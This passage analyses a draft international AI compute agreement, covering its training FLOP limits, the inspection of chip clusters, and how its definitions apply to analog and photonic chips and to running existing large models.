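- Training above $10^{22}$ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
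- Post-training above $10^{23}$ FLOP would be illegal, including further training of models that already exist.
- Any training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP would be illegal.

The draft agreement would require clusters with more than 16 times the computing speed or memory of an H100 to be in declared facilities under inspection, whether they train models or run them. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

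Its definitions handle unconventional training better than current laws do. It counts "mathematical operations", which supports counting those an analog array performs. It also defines training as any process that optimises a model's parameters, whether by gradients or other search methods, so forward-only training would count.

The definition of an AI chip causes more trouble because it covers only chips made on a 28-nanometre process or finer. IBM's 14-nanometre phase-change chips would qualify, but a resistive array on a 130-nanometre process, like the one that ran AGAD, would not, however many were connected. Many photonic chips could also fall outside the definition. The training limits would still apply to machines built from excluded chips, but the rules for finding and inspecting clusters would not. The coalition's technical body could propose a change to the definition.

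Among chips that qualify, the speed limit would affect designs very differently. A chip like Hermes has a TPP of 671, as estimated earlier, so a cluster would need about 377 of them to reach the limit. A single Neurophos core, with a projected TPP of 448,000, would exceed the limit if optical operations count and the manufacturing process is fine enough.

The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes could cover slower chips that hold very large models, but the draft doesn't make clear whether weights stored as conductances or wires count as memory. *Article II* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a treaty version of the same definitions, has no memory limit for clusters.

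Even with the memory limit, a small cluster could run a large model without inspection. A trillion parameters at 4 bits each take up about 500 gigabytes, which leaves room for the KV cache. The agreement allows this partly on purpose, because it aims to stop new training while letting people keep using existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, and many of them had open weights. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from running those models. They argue for acting before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run, because once one exists, controls would also have to cover inference and would be more invasive.
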